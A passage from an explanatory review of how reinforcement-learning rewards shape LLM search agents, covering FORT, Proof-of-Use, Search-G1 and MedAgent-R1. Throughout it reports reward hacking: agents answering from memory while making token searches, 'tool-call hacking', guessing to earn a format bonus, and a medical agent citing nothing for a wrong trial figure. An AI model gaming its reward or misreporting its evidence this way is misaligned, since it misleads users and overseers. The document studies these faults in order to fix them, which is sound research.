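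A single page can also cover several clues. An agent was looking for a Samoan holding company with roots in hospitality, and its first search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and described its tourism and hospitality activities. FORT takes its facts from different pages and databases, and also derives facts that probably no page states, such as how many years older a scientist's adviser was.

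Exact wording can also give away the answer. A question about a Canadian union leader quoted the leader's remark that people "want to work, not protest". The agent searched for the phrase and found Jack Munro. FORT leaves out the names of intermediate entities and makes exact values vaguer, so 1863 becomes the second half of the nineteenth century and an age of 42 becomes a multiple of six.

The last shortcut is answering from memory. In one example, the model was given a question about a coastal town, a Roman conqueror and a naval battle, and had to name the queen who died in the aftermath. It proposed Cleopatra before searching for anything. To avoid this, FORT starts from obscure entities, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page.

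A strong agent then tries to answer each draft question. If the agent needs fewer than 30 retrievals, FORT revises the question once to make it less direct. If the agent can't answer the question, FORT makes the clues more specific.

This blurring can produce questions with more than one right answer. Three annotators checked samples of 50 questions and found that 90% to 94% of the finished ones had a unique answer. Unique answers matter more for reinforcement learning than for imitation, because an outcome reward would penalise an agent for finding a valid answer that differs from the reference.

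### Answers that come before the evidence

To detect the use of memory, the researchers flag each successful run in which the model mentions the answer in its visible text before a search result contains it.

Three annotators read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs without knowing which were flagged. They found that the model had proposed the answer before any retrieved evidence supported it in 89.0% of the flagged runs and 3.0% of the unflagged ones. So the indicator is fairly accurate for what it measures, but it misses runs where the model recalls the answer silently and searches for confirmation. A flag shows only that the question didn't force the agent to discover the answer by searching. The agent may still have checked its answer, for example by guessing Cleopatra and then verifying every clue.

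The researchers ran one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 200 questions from each of several datasets. The table compares FORT with DeepDive, whose questions Zhang and colleagues used for training, and with InfoSeek, OpenSeeker and REDSearcher, three other open datasets for search agents. All columns except accuracy cover only correct runs.

| Dataset | Step at which the answer first appears | Retrieval calls | Answer named before evidence | Accuracy |
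|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

A long run doesn't prove that a question is demanding. OpenSeeker's runs averaged 85 calls, but the answer had typically appeared by the ninth or tenth call. The answer appears much later in FORT's runs than in REDSearcher's, at almost the same accuracy, so the delay isn't just due to the questions being harder to solve.

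FORT is less successful at keeping the model from answering from memory. The model named the answer before a search turned it up more often on FORT than on InfoSeek or DeepDive. This may be partly because searches on InfoSeek find the answer so quickly that the model has little time to guess. FORT's preference for obscure entities seems to help a little, since removing it raised the rate from 12.7% to 15.3% in a separate test on 3,000 questions per version. FORT's main achievement is making the agent search longer before it finds the answer.

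About two thirds of the calls on FORT still came after the answer first appeared, the same proportion as on DeepDive. Some of these calls check the answer and others are detours. An agent trained on an outcome reward might learn to drop both.

### What the new questions do for accuracy

The FORT-Searcher agent learned by supervised fine-tuning alone, on 40,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A version built on a 30B Qwen3 model scored 77.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 57.4% for REDSearcher's agent with the same base model. The two agents also differ in their example trajectories, training and tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. FORT-Searcher can also restart from the original question up to five times when it runs out of turns, which probably raises its score a lot.

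In a more informative comparison within the project, the researchers trained a 4B model on three versions of the questions, using the same teacher and training recipe. The model scored 61.9% on BrowseComp with all six countermeasures, 58.1% with three, and 54.9% with none, so the design of the questions added about 7 points.

Imitation training teaches a model to copy the long searches in its examples, whether or not they were necessary. Nobody has yet shown that FORT's questions would stop an outcome reward from reducing the number of tool calls, as happened under GRPO.

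### Multi-hop questions answered by one passage

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test because it trains the agent by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. It uses self-play, in which one model writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them by searching. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewards the question-writing model for questions that are difficult for the solver.

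Qian and colleagues reran Dr. Zero with two open models, each of which wrote about 20,000 questions labelled as having two to four hops. For each question, the model was supposed to start from a given passage and search for linked facts. One model skipped the search for nearly every question, and the other skipped it for 85%. The starting passage contained the answer to 96.4% of the first model's questions and 83.9% of the second's. One question labelled as four-hop asks on which beach an Australian battalion landed during the invasion of Lae, and the starting passage states that it came ashore on Red Beach.

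A passage can contain the answer without being enough to answer the question, so GPT-4o also attempted 100 of the questions with different amounts of help. It answered 17% from memory, 81% from the starting passage, and 88% from at least one passage on its own. Memory was therefore the smaller problem, and removing questions that a model can answer without searching would have left most of the single-passage questions in place. A difficulty reward doesn't detect these either, because a weak solver can fail on a question that needs only one passage.

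Dr. Free gives the writer a ready-made chain of entities with a passage for each, and rewards it when the whole chain helps more than any shortcut. A frozen model reads the question with some context c and computes ℓ(c), the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. The gain is

g = ℓ(all passages) − max ℓ(shortcut)

where the shortcuts are no passage, the starting passage, the results of one search, and each passage in the chain by itself. The bonus is 3 · tanh(g/3) if g is positive and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds 3.

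One example question is built on a chain from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence. If the starting passage is not among the shortcuts, g is +1.422. The full evidence then makes each answer token about e^1.422 ≈ 4.1 times as likely, on average, as the best remaining shortcut does, and the bonus is about 1.32. If the starting passage is included, g falls to −0.953. That passage alone now gives the best result, making each token about 2.6 times as likely, on average, as the full evidence does. The other passages apparently only interfere. The bonus is then 0, so the writer learns not to produce questions like this one.

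When the writer was trained with this reward, GPT-4o could answer only 3% of its questions from the starting passage and 5% from memory. A 3B solver trained on these questions averaged 37.5% on seven question sets, compared with 34.3% when the writer used the same chains but was rewarded for difficulty. (Three repeat runs of Dr. Free averaged 37.1%, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.) Better questions can improve an agent even if its own reward still depends only on the answer. But the gain is in accuracy, and the agent may or may not have become more careful about evidence.

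### Training the search before the answer

Search-R1 uses ordinary trivia and encyclopaedia questions, some of which a model can answer without searching. Its 3B base model gets 10.6% of Natural Questions and 14.9% of HotpotQA right this way, and an outcome reward gives these answers full credit.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained agents on these two sets with Search-R1's reward and looked for three faults: not searching, repeating the same query, and sending an invalid query, such as a blank one or one with a broken tag. In the 3B agent, 23.36% of runs had at least one of these faults. Of the faulty runs, 19.8% ended in a correct answer, compared with 52.0% of the others.

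The faults may not cause all of that difference, since a hard question can lead an agent to repeat itself. The figures also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because they don't include how often the model made the same mistakes before training.

DeSA, a proposed remedy, has two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent finally answers, so an answer from memory earns nothing. The second stage returns to the usual reward for a correct answer.

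| 3B agent | Runs with a fault | Answer in the retrieved text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.36% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the first stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the second stage | 6.96% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

More than half of the remaining faults disappeared in the second stage, under the same outcome reward that Wang and colleagues blame for them. This suggests that the reward's effect depends heavily on how well the agent already searches. When it searches well, searching leads to more correct answers, so the reward reinforces searching.

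The first stage can also go on too long. After about 50 training steps, the share of correct answers collapsed while retrieval kept improving, because the reward did not depend on the quality of the answer. Wang and colleagues switch to the next stage just before this happens.

They also tried penalizing the faults directly, by subtracting 0.2 from the reward of any faulty run in the first stage. This reduced faults to 5.09% at that point, but the agent evidently learned to avoid repeating queries without learning to find better ones. It found the answer less often during training, and its final accuracy averaged 34.7% across the seven question sets instead of 36.3%.

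The retrieval reward also has a loophole. On the lighthouse question, an agent would earn full marks for retrieving any page that mentions the Sorrel, even if it never learned where Morrow came from.

### Requiring at least two tool calls

The simplest guard is to give no reward to an agent that hasn't searched. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon project that trains an open 106B model in eight stages, one of them for web search. In that stage, a judge model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, but a run can earn a positive reward only if it made at least two successful tool calls.

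The team added this rule to a filter on the questions. Before training, the model attempted each question eight times without tools, and the team removed every question it got right even once. This removed about a quarter of the set.

An earlier version of the reward also included a small bonus for putting the final answer in the required format. The model learned to earn this bonus by guessing without using any tools, so Chang and colleagues removed it. Requiring a minimum number of tool calls does little good if the model can earn another part of the reward without making them.

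In the lighthouse group, the run that guessed made only one search. Under the two-call rule it gets 0, the same as the six failures, and only the run that checked everything gets 1. Rufus-Air subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the checking run has an advantage of +0.875 and the guessing run has one of −0.125. But if the guessing run makes one more successful search, on any subject, its reward returns to 1 and both runs have an advantage of +0.75.

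The rule therefore prevents an agent from earning a reward without calling its tools. It can't ensure that the calls are relevant, that the agent reads the results, or that the answer depends on them, so an agent could learn to make two calls and still answer from memory.

Two calls is also a very low minimum for hard questions. After the search stage, the model averaged 75 rounds of tool use on BrowseComp and 30 on Seal-0, a smaller set of search questions. Its accuracy rose by 3.0 points on BrowseComp and 5.4 on Seal-0, but those gains reflect the whole stage, including the filtering, so they can't be credited to the rule. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still earn a reward for a memorised answer if it uses tools incidentally, and they inspect trajectories to look for such cases.

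## Searches whose results the agent does not use

An agent can make any number of tool calls without basing its reasoning on the text they return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Deng et al., 2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The agent still earns the full reward because its calls are correctly formatted and its answer is correct.

Suppose an agent remembers from its training that the answer to the lighthouse question is the Sorrel. It searches for the lighthouse, for Morrow and for Tarnby, opens the same three pages as the careful run, cites them, and answers "the Sorrel". CaRR would score this run 3 out of 3, because the cited pages support every fact. But the agent would have given the same answer if the pages had been about something else. A reader can open the pages to check whether they support the answer, but can't tell from the trajectory whether the answer depended on them, because that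 requires knowing what the agent would have written after reading different pages.

Ignoring search results does no visible harm while the agent's memory is right, but it causes errors when the retrieved pages are newer or more accurate than what the model learned, which is when a user most needs the search.

### Why search hides the problem better than code

The effects of running code are easy to observe. Suppose an agent runs a program to add up 4,000 expenses in a user's spreadsheet. The agent can't know the total beforehand, so a correct total is good evidence that it used the program's output.

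A correct answer is much weaker evidence that the agent used its results after a web search than after running code, because the model may have seen the same fact in training. A question about last week's news is closer to the spreadsheet example, since the model can't remember the answer. Unused text isn't in itself a sign of trouble either, because a typical search returns several passages, and often only one sentence matters or none does. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewards for format and for the final answer don't measure whether the evidence had any influence.

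### Two signs of unused results

The first sign that the paper describes is a collapse in the variety of tools. Its agents can search the web, search a local collection, open pages in a browser, and query a knowledge graph. If p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, the entropy of the agent's tool use is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

An agent that divides its calls equally among four tools has a tool-call entropy of 2 bits. The entropy is about 0.24 bits if the agent sends 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others, and 0 if it uses only one tool. During training, the entropies of the Proof-of-Use agent and the baseline agent diverged, and Ma and colleagues interpret the baseline's narrowing tool use as tool-call hacking.

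This evidence is quite indirect. An agent may favour web search because it finds most of what it needs there, and an agent that spreads its calls evenly could still ignore all the results. Narrow tool use can hurt performance. On HotpotQA, an untrained system that combined all the sources scored 40.2, against 36.0 for one that chose among them for each question. But that result concerns information the agent fails to find, so it isn't evidence of tool-call hacking, which concerns how the agent uses the text it has found.

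The other sign, which is much closer to the definition, is that the agent still gives the same answer after someone changes the content of the retrieved text. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single example and report no rate, so their paper doesn't establish how common the problem is.

### A verdict and a citation at every step

In Proof-of-Use, all the tools return their results in a common format, as passages with identifiers. After each result, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful, yes or no, and cite the identifiers of the passages it relied on before it moves on.

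A program then checks the citations, including whether the cited identifiers appear in the list the tool returned. The citation reward is the average over all steps from the second onwards, since there is nothing to judge at the first. An agent that answers without calling any tool gets 0.

The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learns this routine by imitating trajectories from GPT-5. Ma and colleagues keep only trajectories of three to ten steps in which every step passes the format and citation checks.

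The citation reward detects invented identifiers, but an agent could satisfy it by always declaring the result helpful and citing the first passage. The method therefore needs a test of whether the agent's verdict depends on the text.

### Swapping the cited text

After the agent labels a result helpful, the training program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures how likely the model is to output "yes". The reward is q − q′, where q is the original probability of a "yes" and q′ is the probability after the replacement.

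In the lighthouse example, the agent reads the biography of Morrow and declares it helpful with a probability of 0.90. The program replaces the biography with a passage on cheese-making.

- If the probability falls to 0.25, the reward is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.
- If it falls only to 0.88, the reward is 0.02, because the verdict barely depended on the text.
- If it rises to 0.95, the reward is −0.05.

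When the agent has declared a result unhelpful, the program instead replaces one returned document with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant to the query. The reward is q′ − q, so an agent whose probability of "yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.70 earns 0.60.

The main experiments use at most one swap per run, at a randomly chosen step with valid citations. A swap takes fairly little compute because the agent doesn't repeat the run, and the model reprocesses only the text from the altered passage to the verdict. With two swaps per run, training was steadier and ended at a higher level.

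The replacement text makes the test easier than it could be. A model can detect that a passage about cheese is unrelated to an architect without using any information from the biography. A harder test would keep the biography and change Tarnby to Kelling.

Swapping unhelpful results for planted passages also rewards the agent for readily accepting those passages as helpful, even though they may be false. This may be harmless if "helpful" only means "worth considering", but an agent that reads the open web also needs to doubt passages that seem tailored to what it is looking for.

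### From supported answers to correct ones

The last part of the reward concerns the final answer and combines two scores from a judge model. The support score measures how far the cited evidence backs the answer, and the correctness score compares the answer with the reference. Their weights change during training:

answer reward = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

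Here c is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, chosen here for illustration, α is about 0.95 when c is 0.2 and about 0.05 when c is 0.8. So the agent first learns to give answers that its evidence supports, and later to give correct ones.

The total reward is the average of the citation, swap and answer rewards, or −1 if the format is invalid. With the same α values, three runs with perfect citations would score as follows.

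| Run | Swap reward | Total early in training | Total late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported, verdict depends on the text | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correct but unsupported, verdict ignores the text | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Wrong but supported, verdict depends on the text | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Early in training, a wrong answer with good citations receives almost as much reward as a right one. Ma and colleagues found that training became very unstable and often collapsed when they removed the support score. With fixed equal weights on support and correctness, agents improved more slowly at first and ended at a lower level than with the gradual shift. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rewarded for evidence in wrong answers did worse than agents trained with plain GRPO.

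Two differences could explain the conflict. The agents in *Proof-of-Use* answer much easier questions in at most ten steps, so they probably have less trouble with long runs that hit a limit. *Proof-of-Use* also reduces the weight on support as accuracy improves, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept theirs constant. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

### Results against DeepResearcher with the same tools

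Ma and colleagues trained their Proof-of-Use agent on two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki). They compared it with the original DeepResearcher, which used two tools, and with a version of DeepResearcher that they retrained with the full set of tools. The table gives the scores, out of 100, that a judge model assigned to the answers. The five lower rows are question sets that the Proof-of-Use agent was not trained on.

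| Question set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher, full tool set | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 66.6 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Adding tools lowered DeepResearcher's scores on five of the seven sets. Proof-of-Use had the same tools and scored highest on all seven. Each set has 512 questions, except Bamboogle, which has 125, so the standard error of a difference on HotpotQA is roughly 3 points. Proof-of-Use's 5.5-point lead over the retrained agent on HotpotQA is suggestive, and its 10.6-point lead on 2Wiki is clear.

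Proof-of-Use also trained on a judge model's correctness score, which could give it an advantage when a judge model grades it. Measured by F1, it still beat the retrained DeepResearcher on every set, by 0.6 to 7.6 points, but on three of them another system scored slightly higher.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from making the agent use its evidence. Unlike DeepResearcher, Proof-of-Use first fine-tuned its agent on GPT-5's trajectories. Imitation alone can't explain the result, because the fine-tuned agent scored only 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2Wiki before reinforcement learning. But the reported comparisons don't include the same fine-tuned agent after reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone, which would have isolated the effect of the other rewards.

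Ma and colleagues also tested both agents on two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and PQArefEval, with a medical literature search tool that neither agent had seen in training. When they added an irrelevant tool, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on BioASQ and from 42.1 to 37.6 on PQArefEval. Proof-of-Use's score fell much less, from 45.6 to 43.9 on BioASQ and from 48.7 to 48.3 on PQArefEval.

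This fits the training, because an agent that has practised rejecting unhelpful results should recover quickly from a useless tool. It is evidence of better tool choice, but an agent could avoid the irrelevant tool and still answer from memory after using the relevant ones.

### What the verdict can't show

The swap reward tests the agent's statement that a passage was helpful. In the lighthouse example, an agent could learn to say "yes" to the biography and "no" to the cheese passage, then ignore both and answer "the Sorrel" from memory. If its cited pages happen to support that answer, it still gets the top reward of 0.88.

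*Proof-of-Use* doesn't measure how often the final answers depend on the evidence, either before or after training. Measuring that requires changing the evidence and having the agent answer again. This method can also be used to evaluate a finished agent, as with the medical agent in the next section.

### Replacing the fact that contains the answer

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters rely on the documents they retrieve. They took runs in which the agent had searched and answered correctly, replaced the correct answer in the retrieved documents with another name or value, and had the model answer again from the altered text. An unchanged answer suggests that the agent was not relying on the altered fact.

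They also gave annotators 180 correct runs from each 3B agent, with the retrieved text unaltered, and asked whether that text supported the answer. The table shows the results for the 3B agents, with accuracy and the replacement test measured on Natural Questions.

| 3B agent | Accuracy | Answer unchanged after replacement | Answer unsupported, per annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to search, no training | 25.0% | 6.9% | 21.1% |
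| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

The agents followed the altered documents more often than the idea of tool-call hacking would suggest. Search-R1 kept its original answer in about one in twenty correct runs, less often than the model that was only prompted to search. The same was true of the 7B agents and on 2Wiki, where the share of unchanged answers for the 3B agent fell from 8.5% before training to 5.8% with Search-R1. So reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did not make the agents more likely to ignore the documents they retrieved.

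Reinforcement learning may not have reduced this behavior much either. If nearly all the correct runs included a search, the unchanged answers make up about 1.7% of all questions for both the prompted model (6.9% of the 25.0% answered correctly) and Search-R1 (4.9% of the 35.2%). Their share of correct runs falls because Search-R1 gets more questions right by using what it retrieves.

This version of Search-R1 got a bonus of 0.5 for answering correctly without searching, which could have moved some answers it gave from memory out of the group that the test covers. The bonus evidently didn't stop it from searching, since it averaged 3.3 searches per question, more than the prompted model's 2.2.

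The annotators judged more answers unsupported than stayed unchanged in the replacement test. The two counts can differ because an agent may take the right name from a passage that doesn't establish the answer. Replacing the name then changes the agent's answer, even though the agent never had good evidence. The test also has nothing to replace in a run whose documents never contain the answer.

### Deleting the evidence gives a very different number

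Cheng and colleagues also removed all the search results but left the agent's queries and reasoning in place. The answer stayed the same in 1,648 (45%) of 3,663 correct runs by the 3B model on Natural Questions.

Memory is a more likely explanation for the unchanged answers than the retained reasoning repeating facts from the search. In a separate check, Cheng and colleagues removed the intermediate reasoning as well, and the share of answers that changed rose only from 72.4% to 74.7%. The 3B model answers 14.2% of Natural Questions correctly without searching, 40% as many as Search-R1 answers correctly with search.

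So the model often didn't need the evidence, but it usually followed the evidence when that evidence contradicted its own answer. The deletion test is useful for avoiding wasted searches, while the replacement test is more informative about whether an agent will repeat outdated facts after retrieving a newer page.

Neither test reliably measures good reasoning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a changed answer may mean that the agent weighed the evidence, copied the nearest name, or got confused by the alteration. An agent may also keep its answer because it recognises the planted fact as false, as a careful reader would.

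Both tests can also miss evidence that matters in the middle of a run. The heritage register that names Morrow doesn't mention the Sorrel, but without the register the agent wouldn't know whose biography to look for. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) examines such cases by removing a document and letting a Wikipedia search agent continue from there. Its main finding is that how useful a document seems on its own doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

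### Should an agent get credit for remembering?

Search-G1 turns the deletion test into a reward. Running the test on every training run would be expensive, so two small classifiers read the model's internal activations and predict the results. One estimates b, the probability that the model can answer the question without searching. The other estimates d, the probability that its answer would change if the search results disappeared. The rewards for correct answers are

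- after a search: 1 + 0.6 · d · (1 − b), minus 0.02 if there was more than one search
- without a search: 1 + 0.5 · b

A wrong answer gets 0.05 whatever its evidence, and an invalid one gets −0.1.

If the model probably doesn't know the answer (b = 0.1) and its answer depends heavily on the search results (d = 0.9), it receives a reward of about 1.49 for searching once, compared with 1.05 for guessing correctly without searching. If it almost certainly knows the answer (b = 0.9), it receives 1.45 for answering directly and 1.01 for a search that adds little (d = 0.2).

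Proof-of-Use creates nearly the opposite incentive. An agent that answers correctly from memory earns no reward for citations or support. With the weights used above, its total reward late in training would be about 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the run that used its evidence.

Search-G1's approach seems sensible for trivia questions, since a search that only confirms a known answer adds time and expense. It would be a bad rule for a report with sources, because readers can't check a claim that comes from the model's memory. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026), whose approach is closer to that of Proof-of-Use, distinguishes searches that confirm a guess from searches whose results change what the agent does next. It penalises steps in which the agent guesses from memory without using what it retrieved.

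Rewarding the agent for depending on evidence improved support for its answers in Search-G1. Annotators judged 18.3% of its correct answers unsupported when it was trained without that part of the reward, compared with 5.0% when it was trained with the full reward. The annotators did not see the classifiers' scores, so their judgments are better evidence than an improvement on the deletion test would be.

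The classifiers need regular retraining, however, because the model's activations and knowledge change during training. Cheng and colleagues retrained them about every 25 updates. For the 3B model on 2Wiki, a classifier for evidence use that they left unchanged was little better than chance by the 150th update. Its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the retrained one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

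Cheng and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, which used GPT-5 to grade whether the evidence supported each answer while training another agent. On the same 600 questions, 35.5% of this agent's answers were correct and supported, compared with 36.0% of Search-G1's.

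## A medical agent that grew more accurate and less faithful to its sources

In the Search-G1 experiments, the share of correct answers that annotators judged unsupported fell after training with an outcome reward. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) report the opposite for a medical agent. An outcome reward made the agent more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims that had no citation or one that didn't support them.

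### Three versions of one agent

The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B and can search clinical guidelines, drug labels, a medical knowledge graph, and abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The software numbers each result. Before answering, the agent writes a short evidence summary, and it is prompted to cite at least one numbered result for every claim.

All three versions begin with supervised fine-tuning on 38,000 trajectories that reached the correct answer and passed an automatic check that the retrieved text supported their claims. The first version receives no further training. The other two are then trained with GRPO, the second with a reward for the correct answer alone and the third with a reward that also depends on its citations.

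Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on four sets of medical questions, most of them multiple choice. For 800 of the questions, a judge model (GPT-5.5) checked each claim in the evidence summary against the results it cited. Three physicians also listed the claims a good summary should contain. The last row of the table shows how much the agent's claims overlapped with their lists, on a scale from 0 to 100.

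| | Fine-tuning only | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Claims uncited or not backed by their own citation | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with the physicians' claims | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |

The second row, which Chen and colleagues call the "fabrication rate", counts claims whose citations are missing or inadequate, even if the claims are true. It doesn't count invented references, which the agent has little opportunity to produce because it cites by number from results that the software returned.

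The two reinforcement learning versions are about equally accurate, since the gap between them is hardly larger than the variation between repeated training runs. A 14B version of the agent followed the same pattern, with 15.2%, 30.5% and 4.3% of its claims uncited or unsupported.

### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent's control over both what it looks for and how it cites what it finds. A model summarising a document supplied by a user, by contrast, works from fixed evidence. If a search agent can already recall the answer, it can run one search, use little of the result, and write the justification from memory. An outcome reward scores this as highly as careful reading.

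One question concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who has already had a heart attack. Both agents trained by reinforcement learning correctly recommend metformin with empagliflozin. The outcome-only agent ran one search, which returned a guideline, and then made three claims:

1. The guideline recommends metformin plus a drug with proven benefits for the heart. The agent cites the guideline, which supports this.
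2. Drugs like empagliflozin reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The agent cites nothing, and the figure is wrong. These events fell by 14%, while deaths from cardiovascular causes fell by 38%.
3. The US label allows empagliflozin down to a certain level of kidney function. The agent again cites nothing.

The agent with the gated reward ran three searches, found the trial and the label as well as the guideline, and cited a source for each claim. A doctor who trusted the outcome-only agent's summary would overestimate one benefit of the drug almost threefold.

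### What happens when the evidence is irrelevant

Chen and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the search results by replacing those results with ones retrieved for other questions. In a second test, they replaced the results with a message that the search had found nothing.

| Accuracy with | Fine-tuning only | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own results | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
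| Results for other questions | 61.3% | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| No results | 57.9% | 67.8% | 54.6% |

Irrelevant text lowered the gated agent's accuracy by 17 points and the outcome-only agent's by only 5. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the outcome reward raised accuracy by 5 points when the agent had its evidence and by 10 when it had none. The agent therefore seems to have learned mostly to answer medical questions from memory.

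The exact drops are uncertain. Chen and colleagues say the test covered the 800 questions, but the first row repeats the averages over the full question sets, and no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives 69.64%. But the outcome-only agent's 11-point lead on irrelevant text doesn't depend on that row, and the two agents are about equally accurate with their own results.

A large drop isn't necessarily good. The irrelevant text may have misled the gated agent, and a user might well prefer an agent that falls back on correct knowledge when a search fails, as long as it marks the answer as unsourced. The test also doesn't show the agent any text that contradicts its memory. Search-R1 often kept its answer when Cheng and colleagues deleted the evidence, but it usually followed documents that contained a different answer. The medical agent might do the same.

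### Missing citations or misleading ones?

The 31.8% combines claims that have no citation with claims whose citation fails, and Chen and colleagues don't report the two separately. Depending on the model, 72% to 98% of claims had a citation. If the outcome-only agent was at the bottom of that range, missing citations would account for most of its 31.8%. Both unsupported claims in the diabetes example lacked a citation.

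The distinction matters because fine-tuning taught the agent to cite, but the outcome reward didn't reinforce citing. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the agent losing a formatting habit. A control agent trained with the outcome reward plus a small bonus for attaching any citation would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

The overlap with the physicians' claims also fell, and a lost habit of citing sources can't easily explain that drop because the score ignores citations. Two physicians then checked 300 claims that had citations, half from each agent trained by reinforcement learning. They judged 29.9% of the outcome-only agent's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the gated agent's. These percentages don't estimate how often citations fail overall, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that the judge model had flagged.

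Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found almost no effect of reinforcement learning when they examined only fully cited answers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents trained from it (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) and gave all four the same five passages for each question. After a model answered, they copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence didn't cite, then ran the model again. The original source was still there, so a model that cites by meaning should still cite that source.

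In one case, the base model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from the model's sentence to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. On Natural Questions, adding words in this way moved the citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of the base model's claims and for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the three agents' claims. Only one of the twelve comparisons between an agent and the base model was statistically significant. On RAGTruth, a set of questions with supplied passages, the rate was 5.9% for R-Search and 2.9% for the base model.

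These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Khan and Bhuyan used fixed passages, so the agents had no control over their evidence, and that control is half of the proposed cause. They also discarded every answer with a missing citation, so they would not have detected an agent that had stopped citing. Search-R1 broke the required format more often than the base model on three of the four question sets, but ReSearch and R-Search broke it slightly less often on all four, so training on answers evidently doesn't always make agents cite less.

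Evidence from reasoning text, where citation format plays no part, is closer to the medical result. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with an outcome reward worsened unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers in small models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used a judge model to check whether search agents' reasoning properly used the text they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's reasoning did so only 56% of the time. This rate was measured after training, so it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered it.

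### How an average score hid the decline

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score the responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities and averaged the scores.

| Quality | Fine-tuning only | Outcome reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Support from cited evidence | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
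| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

With the outcome reward, the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 even though factual support fell by 0.43. A team tracking only the average would have concluded that training made the agent more reliable.

The outcome reward also improved accuracy more than safety on 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical advice. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rose by 9.5 points and safety by only 0.8, a change that could be due to chance. The gated agent scored 13.2 points higher on safety than the outcome-only agent.

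### A correct answer that earns nothing

In the third version, a correct answer earns credit only if every claim in the evidence summary has support. An entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, compares each claim with the results it cites. The claim's score is the highest of these probabilities, or 0 if the claim cites nothing. The support score for the run is then

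F = the average claim score, if every claim scores above 0.7; otherwise −0.5

and the total reward is

R = C · G + 0.2 · V + 0.5 · F − 0.1 · (T / 8)

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. G, the gate, is 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. V is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and T is the number of searches, at most 8.

The table applies this to the diabetes question. The claim scores are invented, and every search returns something relevant. In the second run, the agent cites the guideline for the trial result, which isn't in the guideline.

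| Run | Claim scores | Searches | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
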